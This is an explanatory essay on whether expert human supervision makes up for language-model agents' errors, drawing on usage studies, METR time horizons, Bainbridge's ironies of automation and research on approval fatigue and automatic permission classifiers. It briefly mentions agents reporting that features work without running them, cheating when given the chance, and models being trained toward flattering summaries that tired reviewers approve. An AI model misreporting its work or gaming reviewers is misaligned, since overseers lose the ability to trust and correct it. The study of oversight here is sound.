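# Whether skilled human supervision compensates for language model errors on complex tasks

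## What it means to supervise a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, in response to written instructions. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, so it can open files, run code and revise its output before returning it. Agents now do much of the work in software and data analysis. The operator is the person who directs the agent on a task and is responsible for the result. Execution is producing the work itself, such as writing the code or running the analysis. Supervision is the rest of the work, which consists of setting the goal, planning, splitting the task into parts, and checking and correcting the agent's output. Language models make mistakes, some of them hard to see, and it is an open question how far a skilled operator makes up for them.

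Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divide the work, based on about 400,000 sessions. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A typical session had about four turns, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. The operator therefore has nearly 10,000 words to review, most of them resulting from choices the agent made.

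### One task, from brief to result

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers at a large technology company supervise an agent on the same assignment, a take-home test the company had used to hire data scientists. Job applicants had several days to complete it without AI, while the participants had 30 minutes and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the best models of late 2026.

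The brief called for a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, so that a product manager could decide whether the feature was worth engineering effort. The data described working habits, such as weekly hours in meetings and on email, but did not include who had left. The brief contained a note about this and instructions to construct or simulate the missing column.

Given only the brief, the agent produced a notebook that was fluent and looked complete but had a central flaw, which data scientists call label leakage. Suppose the agent labels as leavers everyone whose meeting and email hours fall below some threshold, then trains a model to predict those labels from the same hours. The model recovers the labeling rule, so its accuracy of 0.90 or more doesn't show whether it can predict who will resign. Fifteen of the 20 participants got as far as a trained model, and 11 of those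 15 models had this flaw.

An operator supervising a language model on a complex task has five things to do, and can catch or miss the model's errors at each one.

- **Specify.** The operator states what the result is for and what would count as done. Here the product manager needs to know whether a real version could work, and a high score on simulated leavers does not help with that.
- **Plan.** Before any code exists, someone has to settle what will stand in for leaving and which columns the model may see. If the operator leaves this open, the agent will settle it.
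- **Decompose.** The operator splits the job into parts small enough to specify and check one at a time, for instance by asking for the label first and looking at it before asking for a model. One participant worked this way because a large block of code arriving all at once was too hard to follow, let alone fix.
- **Check.** The operator compares the output with the evidence for it. A senior designer in the study sent the agent two prompts in the whole session, and the second asked whether the prototype included all the required outputs. It did. The question could not have exposed the leak, because a leaky notebook has all the required outputs too.
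- **Correct.** The operator repairs the fault or sends it back with an instruction. Taking the leaked columns out of the model changes its accuracy and its ranking of important factors, so whatever the notebook concluded from them needs another look.

In real sessions these acts overlap and repeat. A surprising chart sends the operator back to the plan, and sometimes back to the goal.

### Expertise and reliability

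Domain expertise means knowledge of the task's subject, as distinct from skill with the tool. A job title is a poor guide to it. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who spots the case it mishandles at month-end. The accountant is an expert on that task, whereas a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner. Ma and colleagues likewise sorted their participants by self-rated experience and confidence in seven data-science skills rather than by job title, since a product manager may well have a background in data science. Relying on self-ratings is a weakness because people can misjudge their own skill.

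Reliability is the share of finished results that are correct and usable, counting errors that nobody noticed. Those errors make reliability hard to measure, so Ma and colleagues graded each notebook on two scales. The completeness scale measured whether all four required outputs were there. The validity scale measured whether the notebook addressed the missing label, simulated it sensibly, kept it out of the inputs and tested the model on data it had not seen. A notebook could get full marks for completeness and still score badly on validity.

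Large usage studies cannot grade every result by hand. Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", requires a model reading the transcript to judge the session successful and find at least one concrete sign of success, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. An attrition notebook with data leakage could meet that standard if the code ran and the user was pleased. The measure can also miss good work that leaves no such sign.

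### Four kinds of error

What an operator needs to catch a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A factual error is a false statement about the world or the data, such as a citation to a nonexistent study. Anyone with access to the source can check the statement.

An analysis can contain a reasoning error even when each of its statements is true, as with label leakage. Ma and colleagues planted another such error in a second exercise, a flawed analysis of how employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The notebook reported correlations of practically zero (−0.005), but the text beside them explained what a negative correlation would mean. To find the error, the reader has to compare the conclusion with the number.

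Misreading the goal leads to sound work on the wrong question. In the same exercise, the imagined client wanted to know which groups of employees were adopting Copilot and which were not, but the analysis filtered out everyone who had not adopted it. Someone who did not know what the client had asked would see nothing wrong in the code.

Other problems are questionable judgment calls, where competent people may disagree. Examples include how steep a drop in activity should count as leaving, and whether a simple model that a manager can understand is better than a more accurate one that nobody can explain. These questions have no answer key, so a study that counts errors either leaves them out or relies on graders' opinions. Ma and colleagues' graders could judge only whether the simulated label was reasonable.

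### Why long tasks are hard

Small error rates compound over many steps. If a task has twenty steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all twenty right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now add an operator who looks at every step. If the model errs with probability e, and the operator catches and repairs a share c of the errors, then a step ends up wrong with probability e(1 − c), and the whole task of n steps succeeds with probability

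(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If a model errs on 5% of steps in a 20-step task, an operator who catches half of the errors raises the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error from 36% to 60%. An operator who catches 80% raises it to 82%, the same as for an unsupervised model that errs on 1% of steps. To reach 95%, the operator would have to catch about 95% of the errors.

These figures rest on assumptions that later evidence will test. One is that operators perfectly repair every error they catch and never break a correct step. If the operator who catches 80% of errors also breaks one correct step in a hundred, the 82% falls to 67%.

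The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In the attrition task they were not, because one bad choice about the label corrupted everything after it. When errors cluster, more tasks finish without errors than the formula predicts. If all twenty steps succeed or fail together, the unaided model succeeds 95% of the time. The operator's misses cluster as well. An operator who catches every error on four projects out of five, and none on the fifth, still catches 80% on average but gets 87% of projects fully right. All the failures are then in the projects the operator understands least. The formula does not count the time that twenty checks take.

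### What agents can do unaided in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. For OpenAI's GPT-5, in 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as a forum user noted at the time (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*). If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the second figure would have been about 44 minutes. The shortfall suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation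 and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then climbed steadily.

The tasks that models can finish have since grown much longer. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

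The same update included a few tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on these. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own staff to use, and the staff found none good enough. The models had still improved at this task. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had scored "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) offers a likely reason why models do worse on tasks that depend on judgment. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and difficult when success is vague or takes a long time to appear.

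OpenAI has published estimates of how well its agents do the everyday tasks its own researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise is not a clean measure of ability.

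An agent can need human help and still succeed at a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Much of what these agents accomplish on longer tasks is therefore already the joint work of a model and an operator.

### Four meanings of "compensates"

Whether the operator compensates for the model's errors depends on whether the joint result has to beat the expert working alone, the model working alone, a novice with the same model, or a fixed standard of correctness. The invented figures below give the share of correct results on two tasks.

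| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with model | 80% | 95% |
| Expert alone | 70% | 97% |
| Model alone | 85% | 60% |
| Novice with model | 84% | 70% |
| Required standard | 90% | 90% |

On Task A, the expert gains ten points from using the model, so a study that compared experts with and without it would report a success. Supervision fails every other comparison. The model does better alone than with the expert, presumably because the expert overrules more right answers than wrong ones. The novice, who accepts nearly everything, also does better than the expert. The results are reversed on Task B, where the expert greatly improves on a poor model, does far better than the novice and meets the standard, but would have made fewer errors without the model. An employer might still choose to combine the two if that took a fraction of the time.

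Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a model together do better than the person alone, as in Task A. They call it complementarity when the two together do better than either alone, which happens in neither task.

Each comparison suits a different decision. The first helps a firm decide whether to give its experts an agent, and the second helps it decide whether it still needs the experts. The comparison with a novice isolates what expertise adds, since both people have the same model. People who rely on the result, such as patients, care mostly about whether it meets the fixed standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) used a fixed standard to test six models at the research institute Epoch AI on the institute's own work. None of the models, including the two strongest on the institute's capability index, met the standard it sets for employees.

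## Three answers to the question, each in its strongest form

People who build, use or study agents disagree about whether a skilled operator can bring a model's work up to an employer's standard. Practitioners, mostly senior software engineers, say they do this every day. Critics who draw on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expect human checking to fail in the cases where it matters most. Automators expect better models and automatic checks to bring the work up to standard, leaving the operator less and less to add.

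### An experienced operator makes an unreliable model dependable

Vibe coding means building software purely by prompting, with no attention to how the code works. In *Vibe engineering*, Simon Willison (2025) half-jokingly proposed his title as a name for the other extreme, in which seasoned professionals use agents to work faster while staying accountable for what they ship. In February 2026 he reported that "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred term. His central claim is that "AI tools amplify existing expertise", so people who already know more about building software get faster and better results.

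Part of the argument is that an expert can prevent errors before the agent starts, by writing a better brief. A brief always leaves things out, and the agent fills the gaps with whatever comes first. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, describes vibe coding as asking in general terms and getting the first design the model happens to produce. He writes that the same models give "vastly different results" depending on who guides them. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, extends the point beyond software in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. A good brief states the purpose, the limits of the agent's authority, what counts as done and what the agent should check before reporting back. Directors' shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders already do this, and he finds that both work well as prompts. An expert knows what to put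 in such a brief. In the attrition task, an operator who understood label leakage could have told the agent to keep the labeling columns out of the model, which would have prevented the leak.

Instructions don't prevent every error, so practitioners also rely on knowing where errors are likely. An agent may report that a feature works without having run it, or break an unrelated feature with a harmless-looking change. Willison wants a thorough suite of automated tests, ideally written before the code, a version history that makes any change easy to undo, and a preview site where a faulty feature can't hurt customers. He then tests by hand, including the edge cases. He compares agents to "weird digital interns who will absolutely cheat if you give them a chance". He also reviews code, but much of his expertise goes into setting up safeguards that catch errors whether or not he is paying attention.

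The remaining premise is that checking takes less time than producing. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and prompting, waiting and checking take k hours. Someone who tries the agent once, and does the task by hand if it fails, spends k + (1 − p)T hours on average. Delegating therefore saves time whenever

pT > k

Mollick takes his numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compared models' work with that of other experts. The tasks took people about seven hours, and the results took about an hour to check. GPT-5.2 tied or beat the human version 72% of the time, and Mollick puts the average saving at three hours a task. But the calculation assumes that the hour of checking always separates good results from bad ones. An operator who accepts a bad result also saves the seven hours, so the mistake wouldn't show up on a timesheet.

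The better versions of this view don't require people to read everything an agent writes in a day, which nobody can do. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Addy Osmani (2026) lets agents investigate, implement and verify on their own. People set the constraints, decide how much output to sample, keep evidence for audits and are responsible for the decision to release. For antirez, the model is Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel and early on almost stopped writing its code. Torvalds mostly doesn't read patches line by line. He holds the design in his head, talks to the people who maintain each part, and decides which directions the project will take. Here antirez argues that an operator with a few agents is in the same position and has to learn the role as Torvalds did.

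Most of the support for this is testimony from people who are unusually good at their jobs. In July 2026 antirez described building software that runs two large language models, with agents writing all the code. He compared it with other people's implementations and found that some of theirs had more errors. He adds that asking for the result doesn't work and that one has to know the right design. Mollick gave executive MBA students, many of them doctors or managers and few of them coders, four days to create a startup with agents. He judged them roughly ten times further along than earlier students were after a whole semester. That fits the idea that subject knowledge matters more than skill with the tool, but he had no comparison group of novices using the same agents. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts the gain for the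 best users at far more than tenfold, but this is an impression, as Mollick's estimate is.

Software may also be easier to supervise than other work. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says that code mostly either works or doesn't, while it is far harder to tell whether an essay or a lawsuit is any good. He cites a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which had reached 1,228 entries. Even in software, he is "wiped out" by 11 in the morning when he runs four agents in parallel.

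### Human checking fails where people need it most

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked on the control rooms of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she asked what is left for a person to do once engineers have automated everything they can.

Engineers who distrust the operator automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job. The operator has to check that the machine runs properly, and take over or call for help when it doesn't.

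Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand but has since only watched it may have become, in effect, a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

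The person who steps in also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Operators who run a plant by hand keep predictions and decisions about it in mind, which take time to develop. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once after hours of watching must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

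The operator also cannot check the machine's decisions one at a time. Engineers installed the machine because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was too weak to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The last irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

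A better model may not make supervised work more reliable if the operator becomes less vigilant. Suppose a model errs on 5% of steps, and an operator checking each step catches 80% of the errors. One error per hundred steps gets through. If a new model errs on only 1% of steps, but the operator stops checking after weeks of finding nothing, one error per hundred steps still gets through.

That is the extreme case, and Bainbridge's control rooms differ from desk work in two ways. The vigilance experiments dealt with rare signals, whereas agents on hard tasks can still err often, as they did in the attrition task. Her operators also had to act within seconds or minutes, while someone reviewing a notebook can take an afternoon. Bainbridge concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure.

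With agents, the pressure on supervisors comes from the number of actions they must review. Claude Code originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this caused approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Because most commands are harmless, that figure proves little by itself, so the company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

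The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. But low stakes don't explain the decline within a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Fatigue or habit is the more likely cause, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

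*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". The operator has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, while plans, reasoning, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting fluent prose or, as one study of professional developers found, assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper argues that with long use, people also lose the analytical habits and subject knowledge they need to check the agent's work.

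Mitchell and colleagues add a possible danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve. A tired operator approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, they can unintentionally train models to produce more such summaries, which make the next operator even less careful. The evidence for this loop is indirect, for instance that users prefer models that flatter them. Mitchell and colleagues' case for lasting mental decline is also weaker than their case for fatigue, since it relies partly on developers' own reports and on a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a language model.

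Other work supports the claim about overload. *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* (Hendrick) describes a study in which workers who had to monitor agents closely reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those with less demanding AI work. Workers with acute mental exhaustion from AI made major errors 39% more often, though they may also have had harder jobs. Supervising several agents at once increases the load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which reviewers can no longer keep up with the agents, and warns that this can happen long before a failure reveals it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow when an agent moves quickly across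 many systems.

Mitchell and colleagues think developers and employers can fix these problems. Developers could have operators record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor them. An agent could stop before a consequential action and ask the operator what assumption the approval rests on. It could also present a finished unit of work for a single review instead of sending many small prompts, and software could handle whatever needs no judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also drop targets for output volume and make sure that whoever approves the work does not benefit from approving it.

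The paper also recommends that employers measure oversight. If review time stays flat while the work gets more complex, or the operator disagrees with the agent less and less often, the operator may have stopped reviewing. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the operator catches.

Bainbridge had already suggested some of these remedies, such as letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. She also warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would teach operators to distrust it. Planted errors carry the same risk unless operators know about them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that people may game the measures, and that users may dislike systems that curb overreliance. Most of the remedies also take up operator time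 that the agent was supposed to save.

### The operator's contribution shrinks as models improve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that engineers and AI currently do better together than either does alone, but he expects this "centaur phase" to end. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports his comparison with chess. Fifteen to twenty years ago, a person checking a computer's moves could beat any computer or person playing alone, but computers have since surpassed the pair. He said the phase may be "very brief" in software. Amodei's company sells these models, but readers can assess his argument without relying on his word.

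It doesn't depend on operators getting worse, either. Let e again be the model's error rate and c the share of errors the operator repairs, and suppose the operator also spoils a share b of the correct steps. The operator improves the result only while ec is greater than (1 − e)b, which means while

e > b / (b + c)

An operator who repairs 80% of errors and spoils 1% of correct steps improves on any model that errs on more than about 1.2% of steps. Below that error rate, the same operator, with the same skill and attention, makes the result worse. This calculation applies only to steps with a right answer, and the operator still has to decide what purpose the result should serve.

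Some practitioners think that reading code has already passed this point. Antirez still checks all the AI-written code that goes into Redis, but calls this "mostly pointless". He expects reviews by Fable and GPT-5.6 to find far more errors in his latest change than he will, including race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which operations run. He keeps reviewing out of respect for users who will open the files, but would rather spend the time on testing, new ideas and documenting the design. He therefore agrees with the practitioners about design and with the automators about review.

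In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy describes a rule he made at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Agents write, test and revise the code, working from specifications and scenarios. Willison (2026) connects this with the "dark factory", a plant so automated that it can run with the lights off. Doing without reviewers has its own cost, since McCarthy suggests that a company should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which providers bill for model use.

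A team at OpenAI went less far, and still has people direct the work under the motto "Humans steer. Agents execute." *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team spent five months building a software product with no hand-written code, even in the tests. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. The product has daily users inside the company and testers outside it.

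The automators can cite a direct comparison of human and automatic approval. Anthropic ran the 1,053 commands from its experiment through an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Letting either the classifier or the tester veto a command would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default in place of human approval.

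The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It does not check whether an analysis is sound, so it could let the leaky attrition notebook through. Anthropic also gives no figure from the experiment for harmless commands blocked by mistake, the equivalent of b in the formula.

Automators use other checks for other kinds of error. In a remark that Willison (2026) published in September, Boris Cherny of Anthropic holds AI-written production code to a higher standard than human-written code. The company enforces that standard with tests, automated code and security reviews, and programs that probe the software daily for faults. For work that no simple test can check, researchers are developing scalable oversight, which uses methods such as AI assistance to help people judge what they could not judge alone.

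The automators' best evidence is the pace of improvement, which METR's time horizons measure. Willison (2026) says coding agents became reliable enough for daily work in November 2025, and sees another jump, for vibe-coded games, in October 2026. However, models remain weak on METR's judgment tasks, the kind of work where practitioners claim to add the most.

### How each camp answers the others

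The practitioners' best answer to Bainbridge is that their job differs from the one she described. Her operators watched a process that someone else had designed. An engineer who plans the work, sets the tests and questions the agent about its design is still running the process and knows its current state. Anthropic's usage data offer some support, since users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but people who approve nearly everything in one setting still push back in another. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds the more general defense that few of human factors engineers' own procedures and safeguards would work without people who adapt, even though these engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control.

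Practitioners who disagree with the automators argue that a check covers only what someone thought to write down. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, grants that teams can build much of a developer's experience into automatic checks, but says these "can only go so far" and should direct human effort to where it matters most. Operators also take on harder projects when agents improve, as Willison says he has done, so the agents are again working near the limit of what they can do.

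Practitioners appeal to accountability too. Osmani points out that agents cannot bear the consequences of what they do. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that rules like StrongDM's upend how we assign responsibility for software. That is a good reason to make a person answer for the work, but doing so doesn't ensure that the work is correct.

Critics can answer the practitioners with Willison's own experience. In October 2025 he listed a culture of code review among the habits that help people get good results from agents. Seven months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems. He sees an element of "normalization of deviance" in this: each shortcut that turns out fine makes the next one feel safer.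 His twenty-five years of experience helped him notice this change but did not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

Skilled supervisors also have to develop their expertise. Willison (2026) reports a talk by Geoffrey Litt, who argued that people without a rich set of concepts for a project can take only a limited part in it. Antirez has a similar doubt about young programmers, who may never build the mental model his way of working depends on.

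Critics reply to the automators that removing people from routine work recreates the leftover job Bainbridge described. If Anthropic's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The operator is left with the strange cases and the dangerous ones, has had less practice at both, and somebody now has to monitor the classifier too.

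Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned models would not settle the matter, because users want conflicting things and training on the approval of tired reviewers can reward the wrong behavior. An earlier paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), argued that risks to people grow as they cede more control to an agent.

Automators read Willison's confession differently. He stopped reading the code for simple, familiar jobs because the agents kept getting them right, and automators consider time spent confirming correct code wasted. They accept most of what the critics say about human attention and ask why anyone would use breaks, rotations and planted errors to help a human checker who catches 14% of dangerous commands when software catches 89%. Their argument is strong wherever someone can define the error in advance, but it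 is much harder to write a rule that detects when an analysis answers the wrong question.

### Where the three views part

All three camps accept that today's agents make mistakes and that, for now, people should set the goals. They disagree on five points that trials and field data can test.

| | Practitioners expect | Critics expect | Automators expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise raise success? | Yes, and the best operators pull further ahead as tools improve | Yes at first, less as experts tire and lose practice | Yes, but by less with each new model |
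| Does guidance prevent errors? | Yes, a good plan prevents many of them | Partly, but people then trust the plan and stop watching the work | Mostly for weaker models; stronger ones need little beyond the goal |
| Do experts see the errors that remain? | Yes, they know where to look | Often not, especially when errors are rare and sessions long | Some, but automatic reviewers see more |
| Does checking pay? | Yes, it takes a fraction of the time the work would | Only on paper, because cheap checking is usually skimming | Less and less; the time is better spent on tests and specifications |
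| Does a person improve on a stronger model? | Yes, by knowing the purpose and setting of the work | Only if the job keeps the person's own judgment engaged | For a while, then not at all, as in chess |

Short trials favor the practitioners' answer but don't test the critics'. Critics would also expect a rested expert to outperform a novice for an hour, but their prediction is about the same expert after months of approving an agent's work. To test the automators' claims, researchers would have to repeat the same comparison with successive models and see whether the advantage of expertise or guidance shrinks.

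If experts miss most of the remaining errors, that counts against the practitioners' answer but does not decide between the other two. If rotation, unaided practice and better-designed reviews bring the catch rate back up, then the way people were working was at fault, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. But if an automatic reviewer even then finds nearly everything that a rested expert does, employers have little reason to pay for those changes.

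Time savings can be misleading because an operator who skims looks efficient. A study of whether checking is worthwhile has to count both the errors the operator missed and the minutes spent, and compare the results with those of the model working alone.

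## Whether expert operators succeed more often

The largest comparison of expert and novice operators is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which is also the source of the 70% and 20% figures for planning and execution decisions. It covers sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and which of the two more often corrected the other.

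The same model classified each session as a success, partial success or failure, excluding the 7.7% with no clear goal. Verified success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic looked separately at sessions whose transcripts contained solid evidence of trouble, meaning errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
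| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

An abandoned session is one that failed without producing a line of code. On every measure in these data, most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, the level at which a person has a working grasp of the subject. Going from intermediate to expert adds little, which doesn't fit well with the practitioners' claim that the best operators pull further ahead.

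Experts also hand over more work at a time. A novice's prompt typically leads to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from what experts work on. After Anthropic adjusts for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation and a few other factors, each step up the scale adds 9% more actions and 13% more text, which compounds to about 40% and 60% over the four steps from novice to expert. Experts therefore don't seem to succeed by limiting how much the agent does between prompts, and they have more to check after each one.

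Occupation predicts success much less than rated expertise does. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. Among sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and all ten of the largest occupations came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but they may just be more likely to tell the agent that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

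### One transcript, two ratings

The study's weakness is that a single model rated both the user's expertise and the work's success from the same transcript. Asking the agent to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and if the tests pass, the results also provide the evidence needed to count the success as verified.

A difference in how often experts and novices ask for tests could produce the whole gap in their verified success rates. Suppose both groups actually succeed in 60% of their sessions, but experts ask for tests in half of them and novices in a quarter. If only a passing test counts as evidence, verified success is 30% for experts and 15% for novices. Those rates are close to what Anthropic found, even though the quality of the work in this example is the same for both groups.

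Corrections cause a similar problem. An operator who spots a mistake and gets it fixed receives a higher expertise rating and probably also succeeds. An equally knowledgeable operator whose agent makes no mistakes has no such chance to show expertise. When the agent repeatedly corrects the user, the session looks like a novice's and is also more likely to go badly, perhaps because the project was confusing to begin with.

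The looser measures are less vulnerable to this problem. Partial success doesn't require hard evidence, and it still rises from 77% to over 90%. The difference in abandonment is harder to explain away, because abandonment depends partly on whether the session produced any code. Novices in trouble abandoned about three times as many sessions as other users. Expertise probably contributes to these differences, but the ratings can't show how much it raises success.

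The controls can't fully separate expertise from other causes of success either. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and month and a similar estimated value, and it separated software workers from everyone else. This addresses the possibility that experts choose easier kinds of task, or that more of them arrived later, when the models were better. But sessions within each group can still differ. Two people fixing bugs of similar value in the same month may have very different codebases, and the one whose project already has good tests will find it easier both to succeed and to prove it. The estimate of a task's value also comes from the transcript, so a precise brief might make a job look more valuable than a vague one would.

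Comparing experts and novices only in troubled sessions also introduces a selection problem. Anthropic notes in a footnote that experts get into trouble less often, and estimates that the work they get stuck on is worth about twice as much on average as the work novices get stuck on. If the experts' problems are also harder, the gap in recovery may understate their advantage. But novices who get stuck on routine problems may be unusually weak even for novices, which would make the experts' advantage look larger than it is.

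Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, but they could follow the same person across familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which would at least hold patience and general ability fixed. Anthropic's comparison has fewer than two sessions per person on average, so it is mostly between different people.

### Why 33% is not a measure of reliability

Even at the top of the scale, only about a third of sessions reached verified success. Some of the other sessions may also have produced correct work, since good work can leave no hard evidence. The 91–92% figure includes partial successes that somebody still has to finish. The share of correct, usable results could lie anywhere between these two figures, or below the lower one if enough of the verified sessions contain unnoticed errors. Anthropic did not see whether people used the code or threw it away.

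Sonnet 4.6, which judged these sessions, may have missed errors. Ma and colleagues gave the same model to their 20 professionals, and its default solution to the attrition task had label leakage. They also had a newer OpenAI model do preliminary grading of the notebooks, using a rubric that explicitly described the leakage problem. Human graders still had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the item that covered leakage. A model reading a transcript without such a rubric is likely to miss more errors.

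The user's approval isn't much better as evidence, because it may only reflect trust in AI. In the same study, people who were more comfortable trusting AI ended up more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were neither more complete nor more valid.

### Twenty professionals on one task

Unlike Anthropic's study, Ma and colleagues' much smaller one gave everyone the same task and the same agent, and had people grade the results. The researchers split the 20 participants at the widest gap in their self-rated data-science experience, which gave eight experts and 12 novices.

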